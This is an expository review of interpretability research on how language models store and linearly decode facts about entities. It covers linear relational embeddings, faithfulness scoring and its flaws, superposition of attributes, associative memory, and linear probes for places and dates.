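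Salience probably depends in part on how often an entity and its attribute appear together in the training data. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted these co-occurrences for the factual relations in the same dataset and compared each relation's average count with the LRE's success in the editing test. The correlation in the OLMo models is 0.82, higher than for the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Success typically exceeded 90% once the pairs in a relation co-occurred about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B, whether the model reached that count early or late in training. People and their mothers often co-occur far less than this. The name of Will Smith's mother, Caroline Bright, appears only 48 times in GPT-J's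 training data. However, a model can recall a fact without a good LRE for it. OLMo-7B gives a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but editing succeeds for only 44%, and these pairs co-occur about 21 times on average. Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, since that would require retraining models on altered data. In OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker correlation of 0.46 between co-occurrence and faithfulness, and one of 0.57 for the frequency of the object alone.

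### Few answers and unique answers

The lens predicts faithfulness poorly for relations that have very few answers or a different answer for almost every subject. For the continent of a landmark, a straight line fitted to the lens scores predicts a faithfulness of about 0.68, but the actual value is 0.92. There are only five possible continents, so the map can do well without extracting much from the name. Merullo and colleagues dropped this relation from their study because 74% of the answers are Antarctica, so a map that ignored the landmark and always returned *Antarctica* would look fairly faithful. Faithfulness is also higher than predicted for the gender that a first name suggests, which has only two possible answers.

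The fitted line overestimates faithfulness for parents and chief executives. It predicts about 0.45 for fathers, 0.37 for mothers and 0.31 for chief executives, but all three are at 0.07 or below. Salience alone therefore doesn't account for these relations, and the number of answers seems to matter in combination with it.

The two parts of an LRE may explain why it predicts a musician's instrument better than a person's father. The shared constant b can raise the scores of all instruments at once, so the term that depends on the subject, such as Miles Davis, only has to favour *trumpet* over a few rivals. Rohweder and colleagues found support for these separate roles by recombining the parts of different maps. For fathers, the constant can at most favour first names in general, which leaves hundreds of candidates for the subject's term to choose between. If the father's name is barely present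 in the vector, small errors in the map are enough to put another name first.

Capitals are as unique as fathers, but there are few of them and they are highly salient. This explains how their LRE can succeed, though it doesn't show which difference matters more. In this dataset, relations with hundreds of unique answers also tend to have obscure answers, so 28 relations are too few to separate the effects. When Rohweder and colleagues controlled for the number of subjects per answer, the correlation between the lens and faithfulness rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.76, so the two factors seem to contribute separately.

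### Faults in the measurement

If salience makes an attribute decodable, it should also matter within a relation. Among athletes, for example, the LRE should work best for those whose sport ranks high in the lens. For each relation, Rohweder and colleagues correlated the answer's rank in the lens with its rank in the LRE's output. The median correlation is only 0.24, and for universities and occupations the correlation is about −0.4. This could count against their explanation, but they attribute the result to faults in the dataset and the scoring, several of which are easy to verify.

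One problem is that faithfulness is scored on the first token alone. When OLMo-3-7B completes a sentence about where someone studied, its first token is *University* for 54 of the 91 people. A map that returned *University* for everyone would agree with the model in 59% of cases, which is also the faithfulness of the actual LRE. The score is therefore no evidence that the LRE distinguishes one person's university from another's.

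Parents' names have a similar problem, since about 60% of the fathers and mothers in the data share a first token with another person's parent. Shared tokens make accidental agreement more likely, so they cannot explain the low scores. However, to pass the test for George W. Bush, a map has to return *George*, which is a weak indication of who his father is. The father's identity might be easier to decode than his first name, and this test would not detect it.

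The top tokens in the lens may also fit a different person or thing with a similar name. The dataset lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but his top token is *whistlebl*. Rohweder and colleagues trace this to a Norwegian law firm called Thommessen, known for its digital whistleblowing service. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five tokens include *Jewish*, *Israel* and *Holocaust*, which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. The star "rho01 Cnc", in the constellation Cancer, yields *machining* and *manufacturing*, because CNC is also the abbreviation for computer-controlled machine tools.

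In each case, the last tokens of the name seem to outweigh the earlier ones. A model can still attend to the first name when it answers, but a linear map that reads only the last token has no such access. The map could therefore fail for an obscure person even if the relation is linear for everyone the model identifies correctly. Rohweder and colleagues give examples of such mix-ups but don't estimate how common they are, so it's hard to say how much of the failure they explain.

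Scores for years are also unreliable in models other than OLMo-3-7B. LLaMA-13B's tokenizer separates every digit, and the birth years of all the presidents in the data begin with 1, so any map that returns *1* agrees with the model. Hernandez and colleagues left out years for this model. GPT-J's tokenizer keeps some digits together, but the 15 birth years still have only nine different first tokens. Such faults can distort comparisons across relations. In OLMo-3-7B, including the spurious perfect scores for years, which affected two of the 28 relations, would have lowered the correlation that Rohweder and colleagues report between the lens and faithfulness from 0.74 to 0.42.

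### Whether eight examples are enough

None of the five procedures that Hernandez and colleagues compared exceeded 6% for chief executives, but each used at most eight examples. A linear map from companies to their chief executives might still exist and be hard to find with so little data.

Averaging more Jacobians probably would not help, because results level off after about five examples. Better examples might not help either, since Merullo and colleagues found that LREs built from facts the model gets wrong work about as well as those built from facts it gets right. But all these maps rely on local slopes, and a different method might find a linear map that they miss, as one did for the sentence properties that Valer and colleagues tested.

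The best evidence for named entities comes from Lu and colleagues, who fitted their maps to most of the available facts. They classify product makers and constellations as linear relations, but in GPT-J an LRE reproduces only 31% of the answers about makers and 41% of those about constellations. The two results come from different models, but more data and a different fitting method may well have turned some apparent failures into successes.

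Other relations remained nonlinear in their tests, and the models made different errors on them. When a model answers incorrectly about a linear relation, it tends to give an answer of the right type, such as another constellation. For nonlinear relations, it often gives something of the wrong type or invents a name, such as "Salomon Menuhin". In all four models, the correlation between linearity and the share of plausible answers is between 0.75 and 0.82, which suggests that the difference between relations is real and not just a product of how researchers fit the maps. But the number of possible answers may also affect this result, since naming some existing constellation is much easier than naming some existing person's mother.

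Ravfogel and colleagues argue that earlier work missed linear encodings because it used too few examples. Their probes, trained on hundreds of entities per relation, recover many attributes. In two Llama models, the probes correctly predict the first token of the birthplace for 30% and 35% of people. A linear map's accuracy is therefore not always near zero when an attribute has many possible values, as birthplace does.

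Their experiment leaves the question open for the relations that a linear map captures worst. They collected the names of fathers and mothers but did not probe for them, and they had no data on chief executives. The closest relation they tested is the main founder of a company. The parent relations could be tested directly, because the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues lists both the father and the mother of 748 people.

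## What a fitted map picks out

An LRE fitted on capitals gives *Nairobi* for Kenya, but it could do so by encoding the relation "capital of", by encoding something broader such as "city in this country", or by passing on whatever the model associates most strongly with the name. Nairobi fits all three rules because it is Kenya's capital, its largest city and its best-known one. Australia is a better test, since its capital is Canberra and its largest city is Sydney. Faithfulness averages over countries of both kinds, so a high score doesn't show which rule the map has captured.

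### One relation's map on another relation's subjects

One way to find out is to use a map on subjects for which nobody built it. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, did this for all 47 relations in the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues. They computed a map fⱼ for each relation j and applied it to the subjects of every relation l, which gives a table of scores:

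F(j, l) = share of relation l's subjects for which fⱼ gives the right object

They also call this score faithfulness, although they compare the map's output with the correct answer, not with the model's own answer. Most maps work best on their own relation (the diagonal of the table, where j = l), but several scores off the diagonal exceed 0.7, so not every map is specific to its relation.

The researchers assembled 79 relations, many of which share a type of answer. In GPT-J, the relations whose answer is a country form a block. For instance, a map fitted on the countries of cities also works for landmarks, but scores about zero on relations unrelated to countries. Another block contains three relations, which give the gender that GPT-J associates with an occupation, a university degree or a character trait. Each of the three maps scores about 0.65 on all three relations, and the occupation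 map scores higher on traits than the trait map does. The blocks also appear in Llama-3.1-8B and in GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters.

Christ and colleagues conclude that a linear map extracts a coarse property, such as the country connected with a name, and not a particular relation. The country block supports only part of this conclusion. A single map works for both "city in country" and "landmark in country", which is good evidence that GPT-J encodes countries in a similar way for different kinds of entity. It is weaker evidence that a map cannot tell two relations apart, because these are arguably one relation, location, applied to two kinds of subject. Testing that requires one set of subjects and two relations with the same type of answer, such as the country where a person was born and the country where she died.

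Other parts of the table suggest that the shared properties can be narrower than their names. The gender relations formed two blocks instead of the one the researchers expected. One block covers roles such as occupations, and the other covers named people such as authors, athletes and actors. The relations the researchers had grouped under "age" had nothing in common.

Some of the overlap also has little to do with meaning. The map for a word's first letter works well on superlatives, probably because a word like "fastest" often starts with the same token as "fast". The maps for the maker of a computer chip and for the mathematician behind a theorem work on each other's subjects. In names like "Gödel's incompleteness theorem", the answer is part of the name, so the map only has to copy it.

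### Compressing 47 maps into one small structure

Each GPT-J map has a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, so the 47 matrices together contain about 788 million. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a single tensor network, a structure that multiplies several small blocks of numbers together. One matrix, P_in, reduces the subject vector to a short list of, say, 100 numbers. Another, P_out, expands 100 numbers into a full output vector. A third reduces a vector for the relation to a few weights, say r₁ to r₈. The map for a relation is then

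W = P_out (r₁T₁ + r₂T₂ + … + r₈T₈) P_in

where each T is a matrix of 100 by 100 numbers. All relations share the same P_in, P_out and T matrices and differ only in the eight weights. At these sizes, the whole network has 4,096 × (100 + 8 + 100) + 8 × 100 × 100 numbers, or about 930,000. That is roughly 850 times fewer than the separate matrices.

Networks with fewer than a million parameters scored higher than maps computed from Jacobians, which used eight examples each and averaged 0.41. The comparison favored the networks, because the researchers trained them on the correct answers and their scores seem to include the facts used for training. On subjects held back from training, networks for the 79 relations averaged 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always guessing a relation's most common answer. For 22 of the relations, the network did worse than that guess.

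The original dataset has about 11,000 facts, so a network of this size has about 85 parameters per fact and could conceivably memorise many of them. But when Christ and colleagues replaced the subject and object vectors with random ones, small networks could not learn even their training facts. This counts against pure memorisation, because it shows that the networks depend on structure in the language model's own vectors.

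Compression is weaker evidence than cross-application about whether maps are specific to relations. Compression works even on the original 47 relations, where few maps can replace one another. Two maps can depend on the same 100 directions of the subject vector and still combine them differently.

As a harder test, Christ and colleagues held back 20 relations from training and had the network produce a map for each, given only the relation's vector. For 15 of them, the network's map did better than always giving the most common answer, and for 12 it did better than a Jacobian map computed for that relation. But it succeeded only where the new relation was so close to one in training that their maps were interchangeable. With 50 arithmetic relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 13", the same method averaged 0.96 on relations held back from training. This suggests that it can generalise when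 relations lie close together and vary in a regular way, which the relations between entities and their attributes in this dataset apparently do not.

### Swapping the parts of two maps

Comparing countries' capitals with their largest cities comes close to the test that the country block lacks, because both relations have the same subjects and the same type of answer. However, only 18 countries in the original dataset appear in both relations, and in nine of them the capital is also the largest city. Rohweder and colleagues therefore used their 22 countries for which OLMo-3-7B correctly names a capital and a different largest city.

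The researchers combined the constant b from the LRE for one relation with the subject part, βWs, from the LRE for another. They also did this for the sport and playing position of 24 athletes. The table shows how often the result was the right answer for the relation that supplied the constant.

| Constant from | Subjects | With its own subject part | With the paired relation's subject part | With the currency map's subject part | Constant alone |
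| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Playing position | 24 | 19 | 21 | not tested | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | not tested | 6 |

When the subject part of the capital map is replaced with the one from the "largest city" map, it still produces 12 capitals, the same number as with its own subject part. The constant alone produces none. Invented scores for Australia illustrate how both results can be true.

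| | Canberra | Sydney | Ankara | Istanbul |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant of the capital map | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Constant of the largest-city map | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Subject part for Australia, from the largest-city map | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Capital constant + subject part | **7** | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Largest-city constant + subject part | 5 | **8** | 1 | 4 |

The subject part gives Australian cities higher scores than Turkish ones and puts Sydney slightly ahead of Canberra. The capital constant contains no information about Australia, and on its own it would give *Ankara* for every country. But it raises the scores of capitals in general, which is enough to put Canberra ahead of Sydney in the sum. If the subject part determined the relation, adding the capital constant would not change the answer from *Sydney*. The experiment therefore suggests that the constant selects the relation,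 while the subject part supplies the country-specific content.

The model's own components show a similar division. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, examined attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer, in Pythia-2.8B. For the prompt "Germany has capital city", some heads respond to the relation and raise the scores of many capitals, such as London and Rome, whatever the country. Others respond to the name and raise the scores of things connected with Germany, whatever the relation. One of these heads raises the score of *basketball* for Michael Jordan even when the prompt is about his country. Berlin gets the highest score because both kinds of head raise it. The paper also reports mixed heads that use both the name and the relation, so the division is not complete.

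The matrix W also matters. The largest-city map drops from 12 correct answers to eight when it uses the subject part of the capital map, and both city maps lose at least half of their correct answers when they use the subject part of the currency map. W may favour a broad type of content, such as the cities of a country, while the constant may determine which city the map picks out. This would fit the coarse properties that Christ and colleagues found.

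Some of the LRE's errors are also consistent with this explanation. For Morocco and Ivory Coast, it gives *Paris*, a capital with strong ties to both countries but not the capital of either. Other errors, such as giving *Kazakhstan* as the capital of Kazakhstan, are harder to explain this way.

The tie at 12 is partly due to chance. Rohweder and colleagues recomputed the constant 500 times, using eight randomly chosen countries outside the test each time. The capital map then yielded an average of 10.7 correct capitals with its own subject part and 9.7 with the borrowed one, a small difference. The constant alone still yielded almost none.

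The choice of β is a more serious weakness. The researchers set it to 3 after looking at an earlier version of the experiment, which included all 24 athletes and seven of the 22 countries. β sets the weight of the subject part, so a larger value might make the borrowed part strong enough to change *Canberra* to *Sydney*.

The results for athletes are less informative than their high scores suggest. A playing position usually reveals the sport, so a subject part fitted on positions should also contain the sport. There are also few possible answers, and the constant alone gives the right one for six or seven athletes. Fathers and mothers would be the best test because both relations have the same kind of answer, but their LREs fail too often to leave anything to swap.

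### Maps without a constant

If the constant selects the relation, removing it should make the LRE less accurate. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* tests this in GPT-J by comparing the full LRE with the product Ws alone on word pairs from an analogy test.

For 14 relations between forms of a word, such as singular and plural, removing the constant only lowers faithfulness from 95% to 90%. The matrix W alone turns *child* into *children*, *teach* into *teacher* and *invest* into *investment*. In these cases, W must encode the relation itself, since nothing else in the map could distinguish a plural from a profession.

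For the remaining relations, faithfulness drops from 61% to 40% without the constant, as expected if the constant helps to select the relation. But the remaining 40% suggests that W often carries enough information about the relation to get the answer right on its own. These figures are only a rough guide to attributes of names, because the relations include synonyms and the homes of animals as well as facts about entities, such as a person's nationality.

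The constant may contribute more when fewer answers are possible. The same study tested Llama-7B on plurals and the colours of things in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese. Without the constant, faithfulness fell from 68% to 56% for plurals, but from 70% to 19% for colours. Adding a constant to the unchanged subject vector, with no matrix, gave the right colour in 45% of cases. As with instruments, a single constant can favour all the common colours at once, but almost every noun has a different plural.

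### Asking the same question in other words

A map for a person's occupation should not depend on whether the prompt contains "works as a" or "by profession". Hernandez and colleagues found that rewording the prompt hardly changed faithfulness for attributes of people and countries. For superlatives, changing the prompt from a statement to a question lowered faithfulness only from 0.93 to 0.92.

However, they computed a new map for each wording. These maps worked about equally well, but a single map may not work for every wording. A researcher could test this by fitting a map with one prompt and scoring it against the model's answers to another, much as Christ and colleagues did across relations.

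Valer and colleagues varied the wording more widely, but they probed for properties of whole sentences, not attributes of entities. They also trained a new probe for each wording. When they asked for the language of a sentence in English, Italian, Spanish or Chinese, probes on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B matched the model's answers with F1 scores between 0.90 and 0.98. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the scores were between 0.51 and 0.65, and were lowest for Italian and Spanish.

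For the truth of a sentence, changing the permitted answers from "True" and "False" to "Valid" and "Invalid" or "Yes" and "No" made almost no difference in the middle layers, where scores were 0.93 to 0.94 in Llama and 0.90 to 0.92 in Gemma. In Gemma's early layers, the scores varied much more with the choice of words. Testing rewordings at a single layer can therefore make a linear encoding look more or less stable than it is elsewhere in the same model.

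## How several attributes fit into one name's vector

One linear map can read Frédéric Chopin's country of birth from a vector, and another can read his country of death from the same vector. This is possible if the vector is a sum of one vector for each attribute, which researchers call a superposition. Ravfogel and colleagues propose that subject vectors have this form and that a small network picks out the attribute the prompt is about.

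### Two relations with four values each

Suppose there are only four countries, each with a code of two numbers: France (1, 1), Poland (1, −1), Italy (−1, 1) and the United States (−1, −1). A name's vector has four numbers. The country of birth sets the first two, and the country of death sets the last two.

| Name | Country of birth | Country of death | Vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frédéric Chopin | Poland | France | (1, −1, 1, 1) |
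| Enrico Fermi | Italy | United States | (−1, 1, −1, −1) |
| Édith Piaf | France | France | (1, 1, 1, 1) |

Chopin's vector is the sum of (1, −1, 0, 0) for Poland, his country of birth, and (0, 0, 1, 1) for France, his country of death. A linear map for the country of birth copies the first two numbers, (1, −1), and drops the rest, so the country of death has no effect on the result. To find the matching country, the model multiplies the two remaining numbers by the corresponding numbers in each country's code and adds the products. Poland scores 2, France and the United States score 0, and Italy scores −2.

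In a trained model, the attributes don't need separate positions. If all the vectors were rotated the same way, each attribute would be spread over all four numbers, and a different matrix could still read it perfectly. The attributes can also overlap somewhat, as long as the interference is too small to change the answer. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the requirement that features be stored as directions from the requirement that a linear formula can read them. Even when both hold, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

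### Selecting the attribute that the prompt asks for

Both relations in the example have the same four possible answers, so the model needs some way to choose between Poland and France. In the construction of Ravfogel and colleagues, the prompt supplies a number j for the relation, here 1 for birth and 2 for death. Attention combines it with the name's vector, which gives (1, −1, 1, 1, j) for Chopin. An MLP then replaces every number x in block ℓ (the part of the vector for relation ℓ) with

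max(x − p, 0) − max(−x − p, 0), where p = 2|j − ℓ|

For the requested block, p is 0 and x passes through unchanged. For any other block, p is at least 2, and both terms are 0 because x is always 1 or −1. If the prompt asks where Chopin died, the first block becomes (0, 0) and the second stays (1, 1). Adding the blocks gives (1, 1), the code for France. This MLP contains no facts about Chopin and works equally well for Fermi.

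The general theorem covers N subjects and R relations, where each relation pairs every subject with a different one of N possible answers. A one-layer transformer can then answer every question correctly with vectors of size

d = 6R log₂N + 1

and an MLP whose width grows in proportion to R log N. Each answer has a code of 6 log₂N numbers, as in the earlier calculation for 968 fathers. The vector size is nearly proportional to the number of relations but grows slowly with the number of subjects. With 16 relations, doubling the subjects from 4,096 to 8,192 only raises d from 1,153 to 1,249.

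The model still has to store all the facts, and here it stores them in the table of subject vectors, which contains about 6NR log₂N numbers. Ravfogel and colleagues note that a model that keeps the facts in its other weights has a similar total number of parameters. The advantage of using the table is that the network doing the computation can be small.

### Storing the facts in the weights

The rival account is associative memory, in which the subject vectors are random and the weights link each one to its answer. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, analyse how many facts such a memory can hold. For a single relation, the weight matrix is

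W = sum over all subjects x of u(x)e(x)ᵀ

where e(x) is the subject's random vector, of length 1, and u(x) is the vector of its answer. Multiplying W by Chopin's vector e(c) gives

We(c) = u(c) + sum over all other subjects x of (e(x) · e(c)) u(x)

The first term is the right answer and the second is noise. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each dot product in the second term is small, typically about 0.016 for vectors of 4,096 numbers. These products also partly cancel because some are positive and others negative. If every subject has a different answer, the matrix can hold roughly as many facts as it has entries, d², apart from logarithmic factors, compared with only d if the vectors had to be exactly perpendicular.

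When the facts involve several relations, Nichani and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can recall all of them if the number of either attention parameters or MLP parameters grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. In one of their constructions, attention raises the scores of all answers connected with the subject and of all answers possible for the relation. The right answer scores highest because it gets both increases. Chughtai and colleagues found a similar division of labour among attention heads.

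The construction assumes that no two relations share an answer, which is true of presidents and capitals. It would fail for countries of birth and death, because a question about where Chopin was born would raise the scores of Poland and France equally. Ravfogel and colleagues drop this assumption, so their model needs a selector.

The two accounts differ on whether a linear probe fitted on some names can work on other names. It can if subject vectors are sums of attribute vectors, but not if they are random, because then there is no pattern to learn.

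### What training produces

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether training produces vectors of this kind. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with 2 to 16 relations and vectors of 32 to 768 numbers. In one version, training could change the subject vectors. In the other, they froze the subject vectors at their random starting values, as in the associative-memory account.

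With learned vectors, the models memorised all the facts for every number of relations once the vectors had at least 128 dimensions. With frozen vectors, they needed 512 dimensions for 16 relations. The theorem guarantees success in this case only at 1,153 dimensions, so its formula gives a size that is sufficient but larger than necessary.

The rate at which the required vector size grows with the number of subjects is a better test of the theory. For eight relations, the researchers varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768 and looked for the smallest vector that gave 95% accuracy. With learned vectors, this size grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects, as predicted. With frozen vectors, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects when the MLP's width was fixed, and roughly with the square root of that number when the MLP became wider along with the vectors.

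Linear maps fitted to the learned vectors recovered the attributes of held-out subjects almost perfectly, while maps fitted to frozen vectors did no better than chance. In a real model, a map might recover a person's native language just because it correlates with her country of birth. The facts here were random, so one attribute could not be predicted from another. This makes the result cleaner evidence that a vector is a sum of attributes than successful decoding in a real model.

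To test whether the MLP had become a general selector, the researchers froze the whole trained model and drew new random facts for the same subjects. They then calculated new subject vectors from which the fitted linear maps would decode the new attributes. The model answered many questions about the new facts correctly without further training. An MLP that had memorised the old facts should have scored at chance, and the models trained with frozen vectors scored close to chance. So the answers in this small model depend on the linear encoding.

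It is unclear why training produces this solution. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes cases where a model learns structured vectors even though associative storage would be just as compact and easier to find.

### Errors when the vector is too small

If the vector has too few dimensions, the attributes have to share them and interfere with each other. The model should then sometimes return the wrong attribute of the right subject, such as Chopin's country of death instead of his country of birth. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this with 16 relations.

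| Subject vectors | Size | Accuracy | Errors that name another attribute of the same subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned | 24 | 6% | 78% |
| Learned | 32 | 13% | 81% |
| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% |

If wrong answers were random, only 0.37% of them would be another attribute of the same subject. When the model with 48 numbers made an error, the right answer typically ranked third out of 4,096. The frozen models also confuse attributes of the same subject far more often than chance, so these errors alone do not identify the mechanism. The difference between learned and frozen vectors at similar accuracy is better evidence.

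A language model that confuses one capital with another gives the right kind of answer for the wrong subject. Ravfogel and colleagues see a resemblance to the errors in their experiment, but those were usually the reverse, the wrong kind of answer for the right subject. With learned vectors, only about 3% of the errors were answers belonging to a similar subject. The confusion of capitals looks more like a stage of training that Nichani and colleagues found in a simplified transformer. The model first learns which answers fit a relation and ignores the subject, so it gives a random capital when asked for the capital of France.

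### Probes on five language models

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for linear encodings in five pretrained models, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-14B. They used 4,610 real entities and 42 relations. For each relation, they trained an affine map on 80% of the entities and tested it on the rest. The map's target was the decoder head's row for the first token of the right answer. The model multiplies this row by its final hidden state to score that token.

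The table shows the mean reciprocal rank, averaged over the five models. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the right token's rank among all tokens in the vocabulary, so it is 1 if the right token ranks first, 0.5 if it ranks second and 0.1 if it ranks tenth.

| Kind of entity | At the input | At the best layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Companies | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Buildings | 0.37 | 0.56 |
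| Programming languages | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Films | 0.29 | 0.44 |

The increase in a probe's score is more informative than the score itself, because some relations for people, such as gender and century of birth, have so few possible answers that a probe could score well without learning much from the name. In Qwen3-14B, gender and country of birth are among the easier attributes to read, while occupation and religion are among the harder. The best layer is usually between half and four fifths of the way through the network, which is consistent with enrichment.

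Ravfogel and colleagues say in one place that the scores at the input come from the last token of the name, and in another that they come from an average over all its tokens. The difference affects how to interpret the scores, because an average would include the first name, which often reveals gender before any layer has processed the text.

The probes can also read the answer's output vector directly from the subject vector, although Hernandez and colleagues, according to Ravfogel and colleagues, found no linear encoding there. An LRE approximates a hidden state that depends on the prompt, whereas the newer probe predicts the answer's row in the decoder head, which is the same for every prompt. The probe is also trained on many labelled entities, often hundreds, instead of eight.

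Ravfogel and colleagues trained their probe on the right answers, so its success is weaker evidence about how the model gets its answer than an LRE's success is. Their target may still be the more demanding one, as they believe.

Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for the pretrained models is only correlational. They did not change any hidden states in these models, so the probes can't show that a selector reads the attributes. The probes also don't show that the vector contains a separate part for each attribute. Real attributes are related, so a single component for "French" could help a probe predict country of birth, native language and citizenship.

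### Where the sum comes from in a real model

In the small transformers, every subject has its own token, so training can put a person's attributes directly into the starting vector. Real names rarely have their own token. The starting vectors of *Miles* and *Davis* cannot contain one trumpeter's biography, so his attributes have to come from enrichment. The layers' weights must therefore store the facts.

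The two accounts can therefore describe different steps of the same process. Early MLPs may work like an associative memory that adds a person's attributes to the subject vector, and later layers may select one attribute from the sum. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) provides evidence for the first step. In seven models, it identifies neurons in early layers that respond to a particular entity. Activating one of these neurons is often enough to make the model recall facts about that entity, and suppressing them disrupts this recall.

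The process is probably less orderly and more redundant than a theory with one layer of storage and one selector implies. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports that preparing a name's vector for one attribute usually takes several steps in layers that need not be adjacent, and that many other layers can be skipped.

Names with several tokens also make linear decoding harder. Ravfogel and colleagues trained another one-layer model on about 184,000 sentences about real entities. Linear maps from the starting vectors gave the right first token for 71% of held-out cases when the tokenizer split names into words, and for over 97% when every entity had a single token.

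### When an attribute becomes readable at the name

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) studied how the training text affects where a model stores a person's attributes. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and place of work. They drew each attribute independently except the place of work, which depended on the employer. Each biography had six sentences, one for each attribute, and the full name normally appeared only in the first.

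The researchers trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on these biographies until the models predicted the attributes with over 99% accuracy. They then trained linear classifiers on the last layer's hidden states at several positions in each biography. The earliest position was just before the first attribute, when the text contained the person's name but no facts about them. The researchers also allowed a small change to the model's input embeddings, so the classifiers were not entirely linear.

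The last column of the table comes from a different test, in which the researchers fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and then asked them about the other half.

| Biographies of each person in training | Birthplace readable before any attribute | Employer readable before any attribute | Questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 6% | 1–2% | 10% |
| Five wordings, same order | 45% | 6% | 41% |
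| One wording, five orders | 58% | 97% | 70% |
| Five wordings, shuffled order | 100% | 99.9% | 97% |

Always guessing the most common answer would be right 2.5% of the time for birthplace and 1.5% for employer. With one biography per person, the probe therefore can't recover the employer at the name, although the model has memorised the text almost perfectly. The probe's accuracy jumps to nearly 100% only at the position just before the employer appears.

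The likely reason is that a fixed order lets the model predict the employer from the earlier attributes. In effect, it learns that somebody born on 2 October 1996 in Princeton who studied communications at MIT works at Meta. This is enough to complete the biography but not to answer a question that contains only the name. Shuffling the sentences removes this shortcut, because the employer sometimes comes first and the model must then predict it from the name alone. Repeating the full name in every sentence also helps.

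Allen-Zhu and Li also gave the models a name without any biography and trained probes to read the six attributes. The results closely tracked how well the fine-tuned models answered questions. Neither more training nor a larger model solved the problem. A model with 682 million parameters still failed after seeing each person's single biography 1,350 times.

However, only some people need varied biographies. After the researchers added another 100,000 people with five reworded and shuffled biographies each, and fine-tuned the model on questions about them, accuracy on the original people rose from 4% to 87%, though each still had only one biography, with its sentences in random order. The original people's attributes also became easier to read at their names. The model had apparently learned a general way of storing biographies and applied it to people it had seen little text about. Adding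 ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used similar biographies to follow the process during training. Their models first learned how common each attribute value was. Performance then stayed flat for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people, before the models learned facts about individuals. During the flat period, attention from the answer position to the name tokens gradually increased.

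This connection matters because training corrects a model by sending its errors backwards along the paths that produced the answer. If the connection is weak, little of the correction reaches the name's vector. To test this explanation, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model using the attention patterns of one that had already learned the facts, and the flat period disappeared. They measured from the models' predictions when they learned to recall facts about individuals, but did not fit probes to test when those facts became linearly readable.

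## Reading coordinates and dates with linear probes

In the small trained models, every attribute had separate values, such as one employer out of many. Latitudes and years of death lie on a scale, so a prediction can be nearly right. The formula for birth in France used only the sign of a weighted sum, but to read a year, a researcher fits the weights so that the sum itself predicts the year. Reading a place takes one set of weights for latitude and another for longitude, and the two sums give a point on a map.

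A linear probe outputs a number directly, which also avoids a weakness of LREs. An LRE has to produce a token, and tokenizers split years in ways that made several of the LRE scores for years meaningless.

### Six sets of places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark assembled six datasets. One covers places around the world, including cities, lakes and buildings, and comes from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. They excluded places whose English Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 views in three years, since a model might not know them. Two more datasets cover places in the United States and places in New York City. A fourth contains historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, with at most 350 from any decade. The fifth contains songs, films and books released from 1950 to 2020, and the sixth contains *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

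They ran each name through the three Llama-2 models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and stored the hidden state at its last token after every layer. The ridge regression they used has an exact solution:

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

As before, A holds the hidden states and Y the true values, and I is the identity matrix. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares. A larger λ shrinks the weights, mostly along directions in which the hidden states vary little and a fit would pick up noise. The researchers chose λ by leaving out one training name at a time and predicting its value from the others. The table shows R² on separate test names, using hidden states from 60% of the way through the layers.

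| What the probe reads | Names | 7B | 13B | 70B | 70B, nonlinear probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinates, world | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Coordinates, United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Coordinates, New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Year of death | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Release date of a work | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
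| Date of a headline | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

R² rises smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levels off, as expected if enrichment adds these attributes. It also rises with model size on every dataset. The older Pythia models did much worse. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens, compared with two trillion for Llama-2.

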